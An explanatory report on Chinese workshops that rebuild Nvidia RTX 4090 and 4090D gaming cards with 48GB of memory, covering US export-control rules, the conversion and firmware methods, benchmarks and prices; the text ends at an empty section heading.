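# China's rebuilt 48GB RTX 4090 cards and US export controls

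## How the RTX 4090 came under US export controls, 2022 to 2024

Workshops in China build the 48GB RTX 4090, a version of the graphics card that Nvidia, the American chip designer, never sold. They take the processor from an RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, or from an RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version for the Chinese market. They move it to a new circuit board with 48GB of memory instead of 24GB, fit a cooler suited to servers, and sell the card for AI work. The trade grew after October 2023, when the US government restricted exports of the 4090 to China.

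### Graphics cards and AI

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Games use it to compute the colors of millions of pixels per frame. Neural networks run well on it because almost all of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the products. Nvidia's recent gaming chips include circuits for this operation, called Tensor Cores. In its technical paper on the 4090's chip family, Nvidia presents them as a tool for both training and inference. Training means running a model over a large body of data and gradually adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Inference means running the finished model to get answers.

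Both jobs need memory on the card. If the weights and the working data don't fit there, the processor has to wait for the computer's much slower main memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 12 billion weights fills a 24GB card but only half of a 48GB card. Training takes more memory because the computer also has to store the pending adjustments to the weights. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read this data, is a separate property, and on the 4090 it is 1,008GB per second.

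Nvidia also uses the 4090's chip, the AD102, in two 48GB cards, the L40 for data centers and the RTX 6000 Ada for workstations (the latter discussed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090*). The cards differ mostly in the parts around the chip. A 4090 draws 450 watts under a cooler that usually fills three slots or more, which suits a desktop computer but wastes space in a server, where cards stand side by side. Nvidia's strongest data-center products have faster memory stacked next to the processor and fast direct links between GPUs, while a 4090 can reach other cards only through the computer's PCI Express slot. The license for Nvidia's gaming drivers, the software that lets a computer use the card, also rules out data-center deployment, though that is a private contract, not export law.

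### The rule of October 2023

The US first restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, the month the 4090 went on sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted chips that had both a processing performance of at least 4,800 on its scale and a very fast connection to other chips. The 4090 met the first condition but fell far short of the second, so Nvidia could ship it to China freely. Nvidia also designed two data-center chips for China, the A800 and H800, with connections slow enough to stay under the limit, and these were legal too.

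BIS decided that such chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it had restricted. On October 17, 2023, it announced a replacement rule, to take effect on November 17. The new rule dropped the connection-speed condition, according to a guide by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This brought the 4090 under the controls, because the 4,800 threshold stayed the same and the card had always exceeded it.

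The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines the scale, total processing performance or TPP, as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The 2 in the formula reflects the industry's practice of counting each of these as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheet figures normally include this doubling, so multiplying them by the bit length gives the score. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. Manufacturers also advertise higher rates for "sparse" data, where the chip skips some of the zeros, but these rates do not count.

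The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by using a larger number of smaller data-center chips. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600, but that alone would have restricted discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming chips too. Performance density distinguishes new, efficient chips from old ones, and a further criterion, whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers, distinguishes data-center chips from gaming products.

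For exports to China the pieces fit together like this:

| Type of chip | Performance | What the exporter needed from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | A license, which BIS presumes it will deny |
| Data center | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
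| Not data center | TPP of 4,800 or more | Advance notice to BIS |
| Not data center | TPP below 4,800 | Nothing under this control |

The last two rows do not depend on density. According to CSET, officials and lawyers decide whether a chip belongs there by checking for data-center features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and looking at how the company advertises the chip in press releases and data sheets. CSET says these chips are treated more lightly because BIS did not want to control chips that nobody could easily use in a data center to train large AI systems. It was fair to assume that a gaming card in its original form would be hard to use this way, but largely because of its cooler, board and memory, all of which a workshop can replace.

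### TPP of the 4090 and the 4090D

Nvidia's technical paper gives the 4090 a peak of 660.6 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 5,285, about 10 percent above the threshold. The 16-bit peak of 330.3 trillion, multiplied by 16, gives the same result. For training, developers often prefer a 16-bit mode that keeps its running sums at 32 bits for accuracy. On the 4090 this mode runs at half the speed and would score only 2,643, but only the highest score counts. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area of 608.5 square millimeters gives a density of 8.7.

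For the 4090D there seems to be no published 8-bit figure from Nvidia, and its TPP has to come from scaling. Evertiq's *Nvidia unveils sanctions-avoiding games GPU* gives the card 14,592 processing cores, against 16,384 in the 4090. If both run at the same clock speed, the 4090D has 89 percent of the performance and a TPP of about 4,707. That is 2 percent below the threshold, which can hardly be an accident. The 73.5 trillion operations per second in PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* (2024) support the scaling, since Nvidia's comparable number for the 4090 is 82.6 trillion and the ratio is again 89 percent. (The same article gets the formula wrong. It doubles the data-sheet figure a second time, and by that method the 4090D would score about 9,400 and Nvidia could not have sold it.)

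The 4090D uses a cut-down AD102 the same size as the 4090's, so its performance density is about 7.7, well over the 5.92 threshold for data-center chips. If BIS counted the 4090D as a data-center product, exporting it to China would require a full license. To bring a chip of this area below 5.92, Nvidia would have had to cut its TPP to under about 3,600, roughly a third less than the 4090's, and the exporter would still have to notify BIS. The 4090D is legal to export because Nvidia designs and markets it for games.

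### What the "ban" on the 4090 amounted to

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new licensing requirement covered chips including the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. Most people took this as a ban on the gaming card. In a second notice, filed a week later, Nvidia said the government had told it that the requirement applied immediately, without the 30-day wait, to products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers. The 4090 was not among the products named, which Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists. Overclock3D's *RTX 4090 Unbanned* treated the omission as a reprieve, and Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* called the card's position unclear. Under the text of the rule, the original date of November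 17 still applied to the 4090 because the card, though over 4,800, was not a data-center product.

From that date the 4090 was a controlled item, but US law did not ban its export to China outright. License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing) lets an exporter send certain chips to China without a license if it notifies BIS first and BIS does not object within 25 days. CSET uses the 4090 as its example of a chip that qualifies.

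The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), dated December 29, says that eligible products do not go through automatically. BIS reviews each notice for national security concerns, considering the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. It can require a license application instead, which for China starts from a presumption of denial. Each notice may name only one end user, a distributor may not be a party to it, and a confirmation is good only for the exporter that filed. Nothing may go to a military user. A company selling a batch of cards to one identified laboratory could work with these terms, but gaming cards reach their buyers through distributors and shops, and it is hard to see how Nvidia could have kept up a retail business that way.

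Exporters most likely made little or no use of NAC for the 4090, though the public evidence is incomplete. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in February 2024 that the government had not granted the company a license to ship restricted products to China (Fortune, 2024). A NAC confirmation is not a license, so her statement does not quite rule out that some 4090s were exported under NAC. But in April 2024 PC Gamer still described Nvidia as unable to sell the regular 4090 in China. There seems to be no public count of NAC notices for the card. BIS declined to publish even a list of eligible chips, and the law requires it to keep much licensing information confidential.

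The control also had edges that matter for the rebuilding trade:

- Cards that Nvidia and its partners shipped to China before November 17, 2023 had arrived legally, after more than a year of open sales.
- BIS required no notice when a 4090 already inside China changed hands, although the bar on military users still applied.
- Exporters could send the card to many other countries, Vietnam among them, with no notice at all.

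There was some doubt about whether shipments to Chinese companies' foreign branches needed a notice. According to CSET's guide, a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam could receive 4090s freely, while the December FAQ required a notice for any buyer headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a correction that wrote the stricter reading into the regulation. The correction also split the exception in two, keeping the name NAC for shipments that need a notice and creating Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) for transactions that do not.

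### The 4090D goes on sale

Nvidia launched the 4090D on December 28, 2023, six weeks after the control took effect, for sale only in China from January. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company had designed it to comply fully with the export controls and had "extensively engaged with the U.S. government" while developing it. The card kept the original's 24GB of memory and 384-bit memory connection, but its power fell from 450 to 425 watts. Notebookcheck reported that, according to Nvidia, it was about 5 percent slower in games. Notebookcheck also reported that Chinese AI companies were already dismantling ordinary 4090s for reuse, the beginnings of the workshop trade.

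The 4090D legally needed no clearance. Its TPP is below 4,800 and it was not designed or marketed for data centers, so it falls in the bottom row of the table, where the control does not apply. It was less secure politically. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around a cut line to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The 4090D was a gaming chip, but it was fairly clearly redesigned around a cut line. BIS took no action against it.

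In the spring of 2024, some outlets, including PC Gamer, wrongly reported that the 4090D had become illegal to sell in China. They had compared the card's 73.5 teraflops with a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops" mentioned in a BIS clarification. That limit was already in place and applies to complete computer systems. It is measured in adjusted peak performance, which is based on 64-bit arithmetic that gaming cards do slowly. PC Gamer corrected its story on April 4 after hearing from Nvidia. As of April 2024, Nvidia could sell the 4090D in China without a license or a notice, while the 4090 was still subject to export controls.

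### Memory capacity

Neither TPP nor performance density accounts for how much memory a card has. TPP counts operations per second, and performance density divides that count by the area of the logic. In the December FAQ, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters to exclude stacks of high-bandwidth memory from the area because they are "memory, not logic." Small memories on the processor die count toward the area, but the chips around the die on a graphics card's circuit board do not. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS added a ceiling on memory bandwidth to one part of license review but asked applicants only to report memory capacity.

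A 4090 with 48GB therefore still has a TPP of 5,285, the same as with 24GB. A 4090D with 48GB still has a TPP of about 4,700 and stays below the threshold as long as it counts as a product not designed or marketed for data centers.

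## How workshops rebuilt the cards, late 2023 to 2025

The first conversions kept the original 24GB of memory. In late November 2023, about a week after the control on the 4090 took effect, hardware websites picked up photographs from a Chinese factory that was turning gaming cards into compact server cards. Cards with 48GB appeared in the summer of 2024. They needed a different circuit board and altered software, but the main manual step was still moving a large processor from one board to another without ruining it.

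### The blower cards of November 2023

The photographs came from a user of Tieba, a Chinese forum site run by Baidu, who had visited the factory. The Taiwanese article *中國工廠將數千張 RTX 4090 遊戲顯卡拆解,改成適合 AI 使用的版本* quotes the user's post, which said it was openly known that chips were being removed from cards, though many people still could not believe it. Mujtaba's *Chinese Factories Dismantling Thousands of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 “Gaming” GPUs* describes several hundred Palit cards in a single picture. Other pictures showed cards from Gainward, Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*.

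Workers took off the cooler, then removed the AD102 processor and its memory chips from the board. They soldered these parts onto a smaller board, which TechPowerUp (2023) described as a Chinese-made "reference" design. They then fitted a blower, a cooler with one fan that pushes hot air out of the back of the card. They ran graphics stress tests and AI programs on each card before packing it. The leftover bare boards and coolers sold second-hand, often for less than $50.

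The workshops did all this to save space. Each blower card takes up two slots, so four or more fit side by side in a server. The processor and memory were unchanged, and an unmodified 4090 could already do the same AI work, although reports called the rebuilt card an "AI accelerator". Manli, MSI and AFOX had sold their own blower versions of the 4090, but these were scarce even before the rule, and afterwards buyers in China could hardly get one.

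The workshop cards varied in design. *NVIDIA RTX 4090 出現中國重製版*, from UNIKO's Hardware, describes one that imitated the look of Nvidia's Founders Edition. It had a large exhaust grille and a power connector placed for servers, but kept all four of the gaming card's display outputs, which an AI server doesn't need. The same article puts shipments at several thousand cards or more but doesn't explain where the number came from. The photographs are good evidence that at least one factory was converting cards in bulk, but they are not enough to estimate a national total.

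### The Financial Times figures

On January 10, 2024, the Financial Times reported that workshops were stripping thousands of Nvidia gaming cards every month, citing two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. Most outlets repeated a figure from one anonymous manager. He said he had been responsible for taking apart more than 4,000 cards in December, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*.

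Nobody seems to have confirmed his count, but at about 130 cards a day, it is believable for a factory with pallets of stock like those in the photographs. It covers Nvidia gaming cards in general, of which the 4090 was only the most popular, and includes every card dismantled, whether or not it was later finished or sold. The fourfold rise is also weak evidence about the trade as a whole, because a factory just starting up after the control took effect would show a jump like this even if its competitors did not.

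The managers said their main customers were small AI labs and "public enterprises" that had not stockpiled enough proper AI chips before the October rules. TrendForce's *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024) uses "listed companies" instead, so the phrase probably means publicly traded companies rather than state-owned ones. No buyer confirmed the sellers' description by name.

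Nvidia told the newspaper that taking gaming cards apart was not a viable way to build data-center clusters. AI Business reported that Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, called the practice desperate and compared it to making art with a kitchen knife. They objected mostly to large clusters, where slow links between the cards hold back training. A small lab running a trained model on a few cards would not have had that problem.

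Factories were also testing batches of the 4090D. One manager called the performance gap with the 4090 "significant" and doubted that the card was good enough for training large language models. That assessment seems a little doubtful, since the 4090D is only about a tenth slower on paper and has the same memory. Workshops still regularly used it as a donor card, and the earliest 48GB card in the public record is a rebuilt 4090D.

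### Where the donor cards came from

Every rebuilt card needs a processor from an existing donor card. The factory in the Tieba photographs had reportedly received its stock before the rule took effect. Nvidia had sent large numbers of 4090s and AD102 chips to China ahead of the deadline, according to several of the reports. Because these imports were legal, the word "sidestepping" in Tom's Hardware's headline poorly describes what the factory did with them. UNIKO's Hardware expected the supply to run out.

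From January 2024, workshops could also get the 4090D, which Nvidia, unlike with the 4090, kept supplying. By 2025 they were using both the 4090 and the 4090D, from board partners such as Gigabyte, Asus and MSI, according to *RTX 4090 48GB VRAM Modded GPU In China Tested* (Deltia's Gaming, 2025).

Used and broken cards were another source. A card with a cracked board or a dead power circuit often still has a working processor, and its memory chips may still work too. In *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, a 2025 film by the American hardware channel Gamers Nexus, independent repair shops in China explain how they salvage such parts. They take chips off the dead boards of banned GPUs and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

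Then there are cards that go around twice. In the spring of 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes reported that some Chinese data centers were dismantling and refurbishing 48GB 4090Ds and selling them as new, because most of their computing capacity stood idle. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, which passed the report on, was unsure whether the cards had seen any use. If they had, a buyer in 2025 could easily have paid for a "new" card that had already spent a year in a server. (Some donors were smuggled 4090s, a matter for the section on enforcement.)

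### Doubling the memory

The first public sign of a 48GB card was a post on X of August 9, 2024, which TechSpot reproduced. The user, who rented computing time from a Chinese cloud company, had found that it offered a 4090D with 48GB and an RTX 4080 Super, a smaller gaming card, with 32GB instead of 16GB. The post said that both had been around in China since the end of June, but that date rests on the user's word alone. The evidence for the cards consisted of screenshots of log files, with no picture of a card, according to Notebookcheck's *RTX 4090 D with 48 GB and RTX 4080 Super*. From January 2025, videos on the Chinese site Bilibili showed the inside of several versions of the 48GB card, as UNIKO's Hardware's *消費級 AI 神器 RTX 4090 48GB* describes.

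Workshops had enlarged the memory of older cards in simpler ways. The RTX 2080 Ti, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2018, came with 11GB, and technicians doubled it to 22GB by replacing each memory chip with one of twice the capacity. A repair service was still offering this upgrade in July 2026 (Nasir, 2026, *GPU repair service will upgrade the 11GB of VRAM*). The Chinese manufacturer Fengpo increased the RTX 3080's memory from 10GB to 20GB by filling positions on the board that Nvidia had left empty, according to Club386's *Chinese brand Fengpo launches RTX 3080 20GB card*.

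Neither method works on a 4090. Its memory is of a type called GDDR6X, and the largest GDDR6X chips hold 2GB, which is what the card already has. There are no empty positions either. The AD102 reaches its memory through twelve channels, each 32 bits wide, and the standard board has one position per channel, all on the front:

12 channels × 1 chip × 2GB = 24GB

The way out is a board with a clamshell layout, which has another twelve positions on the back, so that two chips share each channel:

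12 channels × 2 chips × 2GB = 48GB

The processor can handle this arrangement, which Nvidia uses with the same chip in its RTX 6000 Ada. The gaming card lacks the wiring to the back of the board, and nobody can add that to a finished board. So a workshop that wants 48GB has to move the processor to a new board, even if the donor card already has a blower cooler.

Bandwidth stays the same because the extra chips bring no extra channels. Each of the 384 data lines carries 21 billion bits per second, and with eight bits to a byte that gives

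384 × 21 ÷ 8 = 1,008GB per second

On a standard board, one chip uses all 32 lines of its channel. In a clamshell, two chips share the channel, using 16 lines each, so each delivers data at half the rate and together they match the single chip. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown* describes a card that fits this layout, with 24 chips of 2GB, the original 384-bit connection and about 1TB per second of bandwidth. Reading the full 48GB once therefore takes about 48 milliseconds, compared with 24 for the original card's 24GB.

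The Russian technician VIK-on demonstrated the conversion on video with an MSI 4090. He moved its processor and twelve memory chips to a clamshell board and took the other twelve chips from defective cards he already had, Tom's Hardware reported. The board came in a kit with a blower cooler and had most of its small components already in place. With such kits, a repair shop that has the right equipment can produce 48GB cards without designing or manufacturing the boards itself.

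### Firmware

Even a correctly soldered card won't use the additional chips until its firmware describes them. Firmware is a small program stored on the card that starts it up and describes the memory to the processor. The standard 4090 firmware describes 24GB. Nvidia also signs its firmware by attaching a cryptographic code that no longer matches if anyone changes the contents, so an altered copy should fail the signature check.

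How the workshops got past this is known only from second-hand accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*, the Russian YouTube channel My Computer took a 48GB card apart and pointed to a breach at Nvidia in which hackers obtained internal tools. The channel said these tools let modders change the memory size that the firmware reports while leaving the signature intact. Hardware Corner repeats this explanation but calls it only likely. Tom's Hardware wrote that VIK-on loaded a leaked, modified firmware himself, while HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* says the board arrived with the firmware already on it. A leak of some kind is plausible, but all of these accounts come from people who handled finished cards or kits. The people who prepared the firmware have not explained how they did it.

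The software improved over time. UNIKO's Hardware reports that early 48GB cards needed a special version of Nvidia's driver, but the card My Computer tested ran on the ordinary one.

The idea seems to have come from the repair trade. In the era of Nvidia's RTX 20 series, launched in 2018, enthusiasts found that modified firmware could switch off individual memory channels. This let repairers save a card with one or two faulty channels and sell it with less memory. It produced odd models such as an RTX 3090 with 20GB instead of 24GB and an RTX 3070 Ti with 6GB instead of 8GB. According to Tom's Hardware, the people modifying firmware then realized that they could also increase the memory.

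### Who designed the board, and where

Accounts of the 48GB board's origin differ. Tom's Hardware, relying on My Computer's teardown, wrote that the board strongly resembled those of the RTX 30 series, but that it was "hard to be certain." The RTX 3090 of 2020 had 24GB of memory in 24 lower-capacity chips, twelve on each side of the board, so a modified 3090 board would have the right number of chip positions.

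UNIKO's Hardware looked at the power circuits and reached a different answer. The 3090 has a separate supply line that the 4090 does not use, and the 4090 needs a 1.2-volt line that the 3090 lacks. The site also compared the 48GB boards in Bilibili videos with the boards in 24GB blower cards. It found about three versions of the 48GB board, two of them nearly alike, which matched the two layouts already used for blower versions of the 4090 and 4090D. It concluded that somebody had combined the 4090 blower board with the double-sided memory of the RTX 6000 Ada, and had strengthened the power supply because the rebuilt card draws up to 450 watts, compared with 300 for the RTX 6000 Ada.

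The power argument is stronger because the supply lines have to suit the particular processor, whereas any board that connects 24 memory chips to a twelve-channel processor will look something like a 3090 around the memory. Both accounts may be partly right, since the RTX 6000 Ada uses plain GDDR6 and a designer who wanted GDDR6X on both sides of the board could have learned from the 3090. Outsiders can't settle the question without the design files. But if UNIKO's Hardware is right, the 48GB board was derived directly from the 24GB blower boards.

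Few of the makers have been identified. My Computer linked its card to Peladin, a Chinese manufacturer of small PCs and graphics cards, because the cooler matched that company's design. Peladin is a reasonable guess for the card's seller, but a weaker one for the maker of its board. UNIKO's Hardware repeats a claim that Bykski, a maker of liquid cooling parts, helped develop a water-cooled version. The factory in the Tieba photographs and the one with the 4,000 cards remain unidentified.

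The evidence that the work happens in Shenzhen, the electronics center next to Hong Kong, is mostly indirect. Two companies there told reporters that about a dozen firms in China repair advanced Nvidia chips, chiefly the H100 data-center GPU, according to Profit's *China's underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans*. One of the two had a background in fixing gaming cards, so the skills certainly exist in Shenzhen. That doesn't show that 48GB 4090s are produced there, and the reports on the Tieba photographs give no city. The skills exist elsewhere too. Gamers Nexus took a high-speed train from Shenzhen "deep into China" to meet a repairer who considered removing and resoldering a GPU the easy part of the job.

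### Noise, heat and wear

The 48GB card that My Computer tested reached 65 decibels under load, with its fan turning at more than 5,000 revolutions per minute. The reviewer compared the noise to an airplane. This hardly matters in a server room, but the blower version is probably too loud for an office or a bedroom, which explains the demand for water-cooled cards.

The cooling worked in a half-hour run of a demanding graphics test. At the end, the processor was at 70 degrees Celsius and the memory at 86, and the clock speed had held steady at about 2.7GHz. The memory is the main concern, because GDDR6X runs hotter than the GDDR6 on Nvidia's own 48GB cards and half of the chips sit on the back, away from the main cooler. On this card, thermal pads and a metal backplate carried heat away from those chips. But half an hour is a short test, since buyers may run the cards day and night.

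Wear is harder to judge. In My Computer's card, the memory chips looked new and carried matching dates, but the processor showed signs of earlier use. The reviewer called it "slightly well done", according to Hardware Corner. VIK-on's card used memory taken from dead cards. Every processor in a rebuilt card has been soldering-hot at least two more times than Nvidia intended, once to remove it from the old board and once to attach it to the new one, and the result depends on who did the work. A buyer has no way to find out, as TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted* noted about the similar 32GB RTX 4080 in August 2026. Nvidia gives no warranty on any of these cards, and there seem to be no published failure rates.

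### Reports of 96GB cards

A 4090 with 96GB is so far only a rumor. It started with a post on X whose writer claimed to have confirmation that a factory was testing such a card, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 with upgraded 96GB VRAM teased* spread it further. A card with 24 memory chip positions would need 4GB GDDR6X chips to reach 96GB, and no manufacturer sells them. Someone in the discussion said the factory had them anyway, another user replied that the card was impossible, and nobody appears to have shown one working.

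Unlike the 4090's memory, the newer RTX 5090's memory comes in 3GB chips. By mid-2025 workshops were already giving the 5090 the same blower conversion as the 4090, according to TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards*. In November 2026 a supposed 96GB version was listed on a Chinese second-hand marketplace as part of a complete PC. HardverFokusz.hu's *96 GB memóriás RTX 5090 tűnt fel Kínában* (2026) lists sixteen 3GB chips, which total 48GB, so the card would need sixteen more on the back to reach 96GB. VIK-on thought the card was actually built on an RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, a workstation card that Nvidia sells with 96GB.

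## What the 48GB cards can do, cost and are used for, 2025 to 2026

A 48GB card calculates no faster than the 4090 it was rebuilt from, but it can hold larger models, which often determines whether a single card can do a job.

### What fits in 48GB

Take a language model with 70 billion weights, a common size among the larger models that anyone can download. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight it needs

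70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35GB

so it fits on a 48GB card but not on a 24GB one. The other 13GB has to hold the working data, which grows with the length of the text that the model is handling.

Bandwidth then sets the speed. Such a model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all the weights from memory. With one user, the card can manage at most

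1,008GB per second ÷ 35GB = about 29 tokens per second

This is several times faster than people read. A server answering many users at once can use each pass through the weights for all of them, so its total output can be much higher.

Training a model takes far more memory per weight than running one. The usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its pending adjustment, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that determine the size of each adjustment. At that rate, 48GB is enough to train 3 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion on the original 24GB card. The practical limit is lower because the card also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the computation. People who adapt an existing model can avoid much of this memory use by freezing its weights at low precision and training only a small set of new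 ones.

### Measured speeds

The most useful tests come from Hardware Corner, which ran the same software (llama.cpp's benchmark on Ubuntu 24.04) on a wide range of cards, using 4-bit versions of every model. The table gives tokens per second for one user with 16,000 tokens in memory, and the site's November 2025 prices. The Qwen3 models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Llama models come from Meta.

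| Card | Price | Qwen3, 8 billion weights | Qwen3, 32 billion | Llama, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 24GB | $2,574 | 104 | 38 | Does not fit |
| RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48GB | $3,100 | 106 | 33 | 18 |
| RTX 6000 Ada, 48GB | $5,000 | 99 | 25 | 14 |
| RTX 5090, 32GB | $2,499 | 145 | 51 | Does not fit |
| RTX Pro 6000, 96GB | $8,000 | 141 | 46 | 28 |

On the small model, the rebuilt card and the original run at about the same speed, as expected from their bandwidth. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the rebuilt card was 14 percent slower, and the site doesn't explain why. The rebuilt card does better with long texts. With 32,000 tokens of text, the original 24GB card couldn't run the larger model, while the rebuilt card produced 26 tokens per second. With 65,000, it produced 18.

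The 70-billion-parameter model runs at 18 tokens per second, well below the ceiling of 29, mostly because the card has to read more data per token than that ceiling assumes. Practical 4-bit formats keep some weights at higher precision, which brings the model to roughly 42GB, and 16,000 tokens of text add about 5GB. Reading 47GB per token lowers the ceiling to about 21 tokens per second. That much data also nearly fills the card's memory, and the 48GB card has no result for this model in the 32,000-token test.

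The rebuilt card generated text 30 percent faster on the 70-billion-parameter model than the RTX 6000 Ada, Nvidia's own 48GB card with the same chip. It also processed the user's prompt 84 percent faster, and both gains are probably due to its higher power limit. The newer RTX 5090 is much faster than both cards on any workload that fits in its 32GB of memory.

There seem to be no published side-by-side tests of a 48GB 4090 and a data-center GPU, so the comparison has to rest on specifications. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, give figures for the 5090 and for two Nvidia data-center products, the A100 of 2020 and the much faster H200:

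| | 48GB RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | A100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 48GB | 32GB | 80GB | 141GB |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 1.0TB | 1.8TB | 2.0TB | 4.8TB |
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second, with sums kept at 32 bits | 165 | 210 | 312 | 990 |
| Connection to other GPUs, both directions, per second | 64GB | 128GB | 600GB | 900GB |

An H200 could in theory generate 137 tokens per second with the 35GB model. The A100 is a closer match for the 4090, but TPP is a poor guide to how the two compare. The 4090 has a TPP of 5,285 and the A100 has 4,992, yet the A100 is nearly twice as fast in the mode that developers often prefer for training.

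That gap may be closing. In October 2026 modders found a way to remove the half-speed limit that Nvidia puts on this mode in gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. The change doubles the 4090's peak rate in this mode, but real programs gain much less, and chatbots hardly speed up because memory bandwidth limits their speed. The card's TPP stays the same because it already counts the faster mode.

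### Many cards together

The connection between GPUs, in the last row of the table, is the hardest limitation to fix. The A100 and H200 have NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, while 4090s have only PCI Express (PCIe) slots. Nvidia's driver also blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so data has to pass through the computer's main memory.

*MAGI-1* (2025), a paper on a video-generating model, reports that memory was the main obstacle to running the model on ordinary 24GB 4090s. The developers fitted a version with 4.5 billion weights onto one card, but they had to spread the 24-billion version over eight, and the processors were partly idle while waiting for PCIe traffic until the developers rearranged the work. Four 48GB cards have as much memory as eight ordinary ones and fewer connections to wait for, so the conversion slightly reduces the communication problem, though it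 doesn't change the PCIe slot.

The best evidence on what a cluster of gaming cards can train comes from Luo and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University. They used RTX 5090s, not 4090s, and said they couldn't get data-center GPUs of the same generation because of "policy and cost constraints." They trained a language model with 2 billion weights from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first phase ran for about ten days on 24 cards and the second for about seven days on 96. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, and they divided the work so that the cards exchanged as little data as possible.

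They also modified the driver to allow direct transfers, which raised the rate from about 15GB to 27GB per second in a test with all eight cards of a server sharing data. The processors reached roughly 73 percent of their theoretical speed on 24 cards, which is very good for any hardware. On 96 cards the output per card fell by about a fifth.

The model did better on average than Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, a 2024 model of similar size, and came close to that model's successor. Luo and colleagues put the cost at $6,900, for 22,514 hours of GPU time at 31 cents each. That figure leaves out failed runs, preliminary experiments, data preparation, networking and salaries, and the hourly rate spreads the purchase of the machines over five years. Buying 96 cards at the $2,499 price in Hardware Corner's list would have cost about $240,000. An investment company also provided some of the computing.

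A similar cluster of 48GB 4090s could probably train the same model, but more slowly. Each card has more memory, but about half the memory bandwidth and PCIe speed. The training run took about 1.7 × 10²² operations. The European Union's threshold for models that may pose systemic risks is 10²⁵, about 600 times more. Gaming cards are good enough for useful research on small models, but the paper gives no evidence that they would work at the larger scale.

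### Prices and margins in 2025

By January 2025 a 48GB 4090D cost around $2,500 in China, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*, which put the RTX 6000 Ada at $7,000. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* describes a water-cooled 4090 version sold in March. In April DigiTimes reported prices of 20,000 to 40,000 yuan ($2,735 to $5,470) for 48GB 4090Ds. Later in the year a 4090 version typically cost about $3,320, and by November Hardware Corner put the price at $3,100.

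The $3,320 figure comes from the Tom's Hardware report on VIK-on's conversion, which also has the cost of the parts. The kit with the board and cooler was $142, and GDDR6X memory chips were $24 each:

$142 + 12 × $24 = $430

A workshop selling at $3,320 therefore had to buy its donor card for less than $2,890 to make a profit, even before labor and failures. The 4090 was already getting scarce, and a donor at Hardware Corner's price of $2,574 would have brought the total cost to $3,004, leaving $316. If one conversion in ten then ruined the card and all its parts, the cost per working card would rise to $3,338, more than the selling price. The business looks very profitable in Tom's Hardware's estimate because it used the 4090's launch price of $1,599.

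A workshop can do well at these prices if it has cheap donor cards, such as ones with cracked boards or old stock from 2023, but it can barely break even if it pays full retail price for working 4090s.

### The memory shortage of 2026

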